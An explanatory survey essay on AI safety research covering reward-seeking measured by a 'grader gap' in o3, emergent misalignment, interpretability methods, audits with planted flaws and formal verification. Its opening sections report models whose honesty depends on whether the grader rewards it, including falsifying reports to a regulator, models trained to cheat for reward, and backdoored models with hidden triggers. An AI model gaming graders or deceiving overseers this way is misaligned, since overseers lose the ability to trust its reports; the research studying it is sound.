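Written reasoning is an unreliable measure of this tendency, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what models believed. They wrote fictional news articles, papers and textbooks and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. One copy read that graders reward a compact style of Python code called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then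 gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

*r*₁ is how often the first copy uses the compact style instead of loops, and *r*₂ is how often the second copy does. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither party would have a gap near zero. This design rules out some simpler explanations, such as that a model uses a coding style more after reading about it.

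The team applied the method to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model that targeted abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. The gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. RL seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

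Another test measured honesty, which matters much more for safety than coding style does. The model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second honesty test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it recognises the test.

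Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose motives they knew more about. Redwood Research had trained one open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward. Its average gap in one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had a weaker tendency to cheat. The team also trained three models to flatter different targets, namely the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target.

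The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its RL stage, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 results, but it is evidence against assuming that RL always produces reward-seeking.

Researchers had partly anticipated reward-seeking. vigji traces the idea to a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, both published before anyone had measured the effect in this way. Like the warning about written reasoning, their argument started from what training rewards. It correctly identified a danger but gave no way to predict which models would seek reward, or how strongly.

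### Toward a theory of how traits spread

The simplest mathematical version of such arguments is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, to which *Fixed or just hidden?* says simple models of learning converge. Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, *R*₁ the average reward of those attempts, and *R*₀ the average reward of the rest. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

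The trait spreads if attempts that show it receive more reward than attempts that don't. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because the factor *p* is small, so its starting frequency can matter as much as its reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more detailed framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to replace qualitative arguments about what RL will do with measurements of the pressures that make a trait more or less common. Removing the pressure that spreads a bad trait would be better than penalising the symptoms, and a developer who knew which pressure was responsible could try to do so.

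The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. As a simplified example, suppose a model is initially 1,000 times as likely to use a habit specific to one environment as to work out what the grader will reward, and that training strengthens either approach by 1% each time it succeeds.

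Training for 1,000 rounds in a single environment strengthens both approaches equally, so the specific habit remains 1,000 times as likely as thinking about the grader. If the 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own specific habit, each habit gets only 100 rounds of practice and becomes 2.7 times as strong. Thinking about the grader works in every environment, so it gets all 1,000 rounds of practice and becomes about 21,000 times as strong. It is then almost eight times as likely as any of the specific habits.

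*Physics of RL*, an essay about a toy model, reaches the same conclusion more carefully. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. In the toy model, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line when its initial likelihood and the variety in training are plotted on logarithmic scales.

This prediction is uncomfortable because developers have good reasons to vary training. It might also explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3 if o3's training was more varied, but neither experiment was designed to test that explanation.

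Apollo Research has tested the framework on several models and RL pipelines. These tests improve on verbal arguments, but a framework can accurately describe how a trait spread without being able to predict the result of a new run. To make a prediction with the replicator equation, a forecaster would need to know *R*₁ and *R*₀ before training, and both change as the model improves. Someone would also have to think of the trait in order to measure it, and before Betley's experiment, few people would have thought to check whether a coding assistant wanted to enslave humanity.

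The information available to a model during training also affects which trait it develops. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies models trained by RL to satisfy users who want emotional support, some of whom are at fault in the situations they describe. When the model had information showing which users were susceptible, it learned to target them. In the more common case, it lacked that information and became more likely to take every user's side, though it could still identify who was at fault. These two outcomes call for different remedies, but an average satisfaction score would not distinguish them.

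### Have the explanations predicted anything new?

Explaining a surprising result is much easier than predicting it, so a fair test of the explanations for emergent misalignment is how well they have predicted later results.

The most popular explanation involves *personas*. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people and can imitate them. On this view, training on code with undisclosed security flaws makes the model more likely to write as a character who would sabotage a user, and such a character would also give bad advice about other things. OpenAI researchers have since reported an internal feature that fits this explanation.

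The persona explanation implies that bad behaviour should stay narrow if the training examples supply an innocent reason for it, because a helpful character might then do the same thing. Further experiments have confirmed this. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* cites two papers which found that the context given during training can limit the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning. The prediction was not very risky, since Betley's own control with the security class had already suggested the same result, but it gave developers a technique they can use.

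A different explanation is that general malice is easier to learn than malice restricted to code. Intelligibberish summarises experiments in which the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and held up better when researchers disturbed the weights. Wilson uses a similar preference for simple solutions to explain generalisation, but here the easier solution to find is the dangerous one.

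If this explanation is right, changing the details of training should not easily produce the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong examples of a model that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned in general. This agrees with the prediction, although a wider search might still find such a model.

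The same team came closer to a real forecast. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded models' internal activity on the test questions and used it to predict detailed alignment scores after the fine-tuning. So some of the unevenness of emergent misalignment, in which a model answers one question badly and another well, seems to be present in the model beforehand. A developer could use this to decide which questions to test most carefully. But such a predictor has to be trained on fine-tuning runs that have already gone wrong, so it could not have predicted the first one.

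## Does looking inside a network tell us what it will do?

Once a model has been trained, researchers can study its internal computations and don't have to forecast its behaviour from how it was trained. They have convincingly traced how models reach some individual answers, and they can detect some properties of a prompt with very high accuracy. But they cannot explain most of what a large model computes, so they have little basis for saying that it contains no dangerous mechanism.

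### Concepts as directions

A transformer's layers share one running list of activations for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. *MLP layers* consist of simple units, usually called neurons, like those in the first section.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that a concept in a neural network usually spreads across many activations, and that one neuron may take part in several computations that seem unrelated. This makes networks harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for a single concept, such as cats or deception. In many experiments, though, a concept behaves approximately like a *direction*, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Researchers can measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching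 number in the pattern and adding up the results. They can strengthen the concept by adding some of the pattern to the activations. They call a concept-like component of this kind a *feature*.

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, A, B and C, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and projecting them onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only A, at its correct value of 1. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure only about 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

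This is called *superposition*. It makes individual neurons hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several concepts, as the first neuron in the example does to all three. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*.

### Untangling the features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

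$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c$$

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, which researchers label by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

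In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had since found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

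Changing a feature inside a network and observing how the output changes is a causal test. This test matters because a direction in the network's activations can track a concept without affecting the output.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features in its data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

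Even the causal test needs a control, such as applying the same method to an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard statistical methods of the time identified brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation deserves more trust if the same method doesn't produce a plausible one for an untrained network.

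### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) moved from studying single features to studying the steps between them. They used a method called *circuit tracing* on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic.

The researchers first trained a *replacement model*, which approximates the original model's MLP neurons using 30 million features. For each prompt, they added terms to correct its errors and copied the attention patterns from the original model. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, removed the weak connections, and grouped by hand the features with related meanings. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

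In one example, the model correctly answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut also operated alongside these steps.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The team tested it by changing activations in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and changed the output to other state capitals. The team then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to Sacramento. A model that had only memorised the phrase would not be expected to switch to the right capital.

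Another experiment found that the model planned a rhyme in advance. The model had to write a line of verse that rhymed with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the new line. Changing those features at the line break changed the line's last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

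These are predictions about behaviour, but each covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there the diagrams captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The correction terms have no interpretation, and the method does not explain why the attention layers moved the information they did.

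### When a simpler tool wins

A *linear probe* learns a direction from labelled examples and scores new activations by how far they point in that direction. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders on a practical safety task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

The study used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, wording designed to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous-looking text. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

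The linear probe scored 0.999 on the final test. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on ordinary test prompts but clearly worse on the final test. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

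Part of the problem is that an autoencoder loses information. When the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the final test, which involved a distribution shift.

The autoencoders did reveal a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws too, and that adding autoencoders to other methods brought no consistent gain. The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

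Even a probe that scores 0.999 can flag far more harmless prompts than harmful ones in a real product if harmful prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of the harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless ones. Among a million prompts, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Because a probe takes little compute, it would still be a good first filter before a slower check. It also needs labelled examples, which are easy to collect for harmful requests and much harder to collect for a model's own deception.

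### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to interpret directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence.

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90% of *neuron poles* had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two successes. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

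Many neurons that look polysemantic may have started with one idea and spread to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

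Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a harder test, researchers removed a neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description alone. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Two other groups have reached compatible results using different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons for circuit tracing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to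 a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John, which explains why it responds to two otherwise unrelated questions. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

The 90% and the 1% measure different things. Cammarata measures how many jobs a neuron pole has across all the text it processes, while Shone and Dunlap measure how often a neuron does two unrelated jobs at the same moment. A neuron could have many jobs across all that text but rarely do two unrelated ones at once.

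These results do not rule out superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the shared list that the neurons write to, because there is much more need for compression there. Linsefors does not expect it in the neurons, where it would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read the neurons and still struggle to read the residual stream.

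Critics have so far disputed what clean neurons would imply more than the 90% figure itself. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be interpreted, which is roughly Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. Someone who understood each of the others would still have to understand how they work together. The critics have promised a direct test of the 90% figure but have not yet published it.

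Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods work on those laboratories' private architectures. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters, so size alone does not seem to be an obstacle.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a problem for any method that treats concepts as directions. Hewitt trained a single pattern that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also found pairs of patterns that each promoted one task but, when added together, promoted an unrelated one. A direction labelled "honesty" may therefore match its label at the strengths researchers tested but not at others.

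### Reliable detection by 2027?

Amodei's essay gives the best-known argument for relying on interpretability. A deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners want, so questioning it is unreliable, but looking inside might reveal the deception. Amodei hopes for a tool like an MRI scan that would very probably identify lying, power-seeking and many other problems. He set Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and separately bet that a true MRI for AI would arrive within 5–10 years.

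At the end of 2026, reliable diagnosis still looks distant, although work on reading neurons has advanced faster than Amodei could have counted on. In June, Anthropic researchers wrote that many features concern matters irrelevant to safety, such as syntax, and that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Studying transcripts this way "continues to be unwieldy", although averaging the activations over a whole conversational turn may help.

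Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind comparison, once hoped that interpretability would be highly reliable, but argued against that view in 2025. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests are deeply flawed but thinks the internal methods are too. The tools miss things, nobody has a complete list of true features to check them against, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools cannot read. Models also seem to contain many messy special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several safeguards, including checks on a model's written reasoning. A flawed method can still add safety if it catches problems that the others miss.

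Nanda's prediction is about superintelligent systems and the current approach to research. It doesn't rule out that AIs doing research could find a better approach, and that possibility matters more now that AI agents write and test the neuron descriptions at Goodfire.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to the research programme itself in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to an account of small parts that a person could understand. They preferred to start with patterns of activity across the network that correspond to traits such as honesty.

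The evidence since then is mixed. The DeepMind result supports them, because one direction learned from examples worked better than a catalogue of parts. The neuron results weaken their case for pessimism about the parts, although the growing number of neurons per token supports their point about complexity. Hewitt's experiments are a reason for caution about the top-down approach too, since it also usually relies on directions.

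The ambitious and pragmatic camps would judge these results differently. Clean neurons make it more plausible that researchers could reach the full account Leo Gao wants. Pragmatists ask whether a tool beats the alternatives on a task today, and by that standard neurons do only moderately well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods.

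The same work shows why a pragmatist might still want to look inside a network. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from a model. Most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores could have believed the knowledge was gone.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose auditors search a model for a deceptive mechanism and find none. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. If *p* is the chance of a deceptive mechanism before the audit, *d* is the chance that the audit would detect it, and the auditors never raise a false alarm, then the chance that one remains after a clean result is

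$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With a 10% chance beforehand, the results are:

| Chance that the audit detects the mechanism | Chance of a mechanism after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

So the inference from "we found no deceptive mechanism" to "there is none" is not worthless, but a weak search barely changes the odds.

The detection rate depends partly on how complete the map is. Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be about 3% of them. If the map contained a random 3% of features, it would have a 3% chance of including a deceptive mechanism that used a single feature. The chance of including at least one feature would be 26% for a mechanism with ten and 95% for a mechanism with a hundred. An incomplete map could therefore be enough to catch a mechanism with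 many features, if the auditors recognise one when they see it.

An autoencoder is more likely to miss rare features than common ones. It is trained to make reconstruction accurate on average, and a feature that is active once in a million tokens barely affects that average. It is therefore likely to miss a mechanism that produces treacherous behavior only rarely.

The neuron results have a similar gap. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which is thousands of times the rise caused by disastrous errors on one token in a million in the earlier example. The activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could easily include a mechanism that causes such errors. A good average score is not enough to rule that out. Auditors would need something closer to a proof that the unexplained part of the network cannot produce the harm in any situation the claim covers.

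The auditors also have to examine the network while the mechanism is active, or find the mechanism in the weights. For example, the model from the insecure-code experiments that misbehaved only after a trigger phrase might show nothing unusual in its activations on any prompt without that phrase.

### Audits with planted flaws

Developers can measure how often audits find flaws by planting flaws on purpose. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. The exercise shows that such audits can work, but one planted flaw is too few to measure precisely how often they do.

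Many independent trials could measure how reliably auditors find planted flaws. If auditors find all *n* flaws, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is *d*, where *d*ⁿ = 0.05. Finding 10 out of 10 therefore implies a detection rate of at least 74%. Auditors would need to find 59 out of 59 to establish a rate of at least 95%, and 299 out of 299 to establish at least 99%. The trials should also include models without a planted flaw, to measure false alarms, and auditors without interpretability tools, to measure how much the tools help.

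Researchers can plant flaws in a model to test methods that read its weights directly. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. These comparisons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. An auditor who works from the weights does not have to guess the trigger first.

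This approach works best when a short stage of fine-tuning introduces the flaw and the auditor has a clean copy of the model from before that stage. If a disposition develops gradually over a long reinforcement learning run, there may be no clean copy to compare with. A detection rate measured on planted flaws applies to natural ones only if they are about equally hard to find, and a model that has learned to conceal a flaw from its auditors may be much harder to catch than one in which a red team quickly planted a flaw.

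## Can the behaviour of a trained network be proved?

An audit can miss a flaw, but a proof covers every case within its scope. *Formal verification* of a network starts with a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. A program called a *verifier* then tries to prove that the condition always holds, or to find a *counterexample*, an input in the set that breaks it. Researchers have proved useful properties of real networks this way, but the networks are small or the properties narrow. Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI also have no formal definition.

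### A proof by hand

Suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden units, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and its output *y* is their sum. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network at once. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*. Each ReLU turns negative values into zero, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same *x*. The first unit reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is −1, so their sum never reaches 2.

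Splitting the interval solves the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* is between 0 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0, and *y* is again between 0 and 1. These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.

The number of cases is a problem because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split. With *n* such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

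Verifiers therefore try to tighten their bounds before they split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the lines gives

$$y \le \frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

The *x* cancels, and the proof needs no splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less well and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so the best tools combine these bounds with splitting.

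### Does computability theory rule it out?

One objection is that Rice's theorem, published in 1953, makes proofs about AI behaviour impossible in principle. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular thing, such as print a harmful sentence. If such an algorithm existed, it could also be used to decide whether any given program ever finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs the given one and prints the sentence once it finishes, then use the algorithm to decide whether the sentence ever appears. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

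The theorem is about all programs at once, so proving a property of one program may still be possible. It also does not apply to checking conditions like *y* ≤ 1.5 on ordinary ReLU networks. Once a verifier fixes whether each ReLU is on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. The number of on/off combinations is finite, so the verifier always finishes if it has enough time.

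Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that can write and run programs with no limit on time or memory. Even then, a verifier can return "unknown", and engineers can limit the agent or reject any design they can't prove safe.

The practical obstacle is computing time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. The network's inputs represent the variables. One output reaches 1 only if the choice satisfies every condition, and another is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. Finding a counterexample therefore means solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle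 quickly, and nobody knows a method that does so in time that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size.

### From 300 units to millions of parameters

In 2017 Guy Katz and co-workers verified properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. The annual verification competition now includes 186 checks on these networks and allows 116 seconds for each.

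The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The competition has grown since 2025, when it had eight teams and 16 main-track benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

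The 94% applies to the competition's problems, not to neural networks in general. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel, so its size is a poor guide to their difficulty. The vision transformers have just two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images. For these networks, the verifier must prove that changing every pixel value by up to one brightness level out of 255 cannot change the label.

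Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for image classifiers trained to resist changes of a given size. With changes of up to 2/255, one classifier labelled 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.04% of test images would get the correct label under any such change. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.19% and 35.49%.

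These proofs are local, meaning that each covers only one image and others very close to it. The makers of the driverless tractor could prove that the network will still detect the person in a particular photograph after small changes in brightness, but that proof would not cover the next photograph. Verifiers can attempt much broader proofs when a few numbers describe the whole situation. One benchmark has nine control tasks, each with two to six such numbers, and requires a proof that covers every state within stated limits.

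Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round the numbers when they run it. The organisers want to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

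Most verifiers work without an account of how a network performs its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an account reduces the computation a proof needs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

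Each input consists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Researchers could run a network on all of them, a brute-force proof that gives its exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

By examining the weights, the researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to. Because an attention layer outputs a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, must also be right on the inputs that combine them. Checking only the simpler inputs and reusing intermediate results cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million. Using the whole explanation cut it further but gave a much weaker guarantee.

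| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which every unexplained error is as harmful as possible and they all add up, as the pixel changes in an adversarial example do. In that case, 100 shifts of 0.01 total 1, although shifts in random directions would mostly cancel and total about 0.1. In one attempt, these worst-case errors compounded until the guarantee was worthless, although the actual error was small. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

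*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a proof that takes less computation. That may be the method's most practical use for now. Gross and colleagues first applied it to transformers with no MLP layers and left larger models to future work.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which funded that project, is now trying to avoid the worst-case assumption. Its researchers want to treat the unexplained parts of a network as random until they find a reason not to. On that assumption, the expected total of the 100 shifts above would be about 0.1. Such an estimate can be wrong, so it isn't a proof.

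ARC's approach also differs from testing. ARC imagines an estimator whose explanation of a network suggests an average output of zero. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator should instead return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because nothing in its explanation yet implies that the other inputs behave the same way. Given an explanation of why the output is always 1, it could return 1.

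ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Most of the evidence comes from the random, untrained networks described in the first section. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and high enough precision, their method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof applies to networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs. In experiments with ReLU networks, the advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers but shrank with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling.

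The results for rare events are more encouraging. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs would usually produce no such event.

Trained networks are harder to analyse than random ones. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, which ordinary testing would probably miss. In experiments on transformers with one to four layers, methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but the best methods that ignored the internals did better still. ARC has since launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve its estimates for random networks.

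If the estimates become good enough, ARC plans to train a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of network behaviour very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training a network to behave that way.

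### Guaranteed Safe AI

A complete safety argument also has to cover what happens outside the network. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-workers proposed a three-part framework for this, *Guaranteed Safe AI*. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

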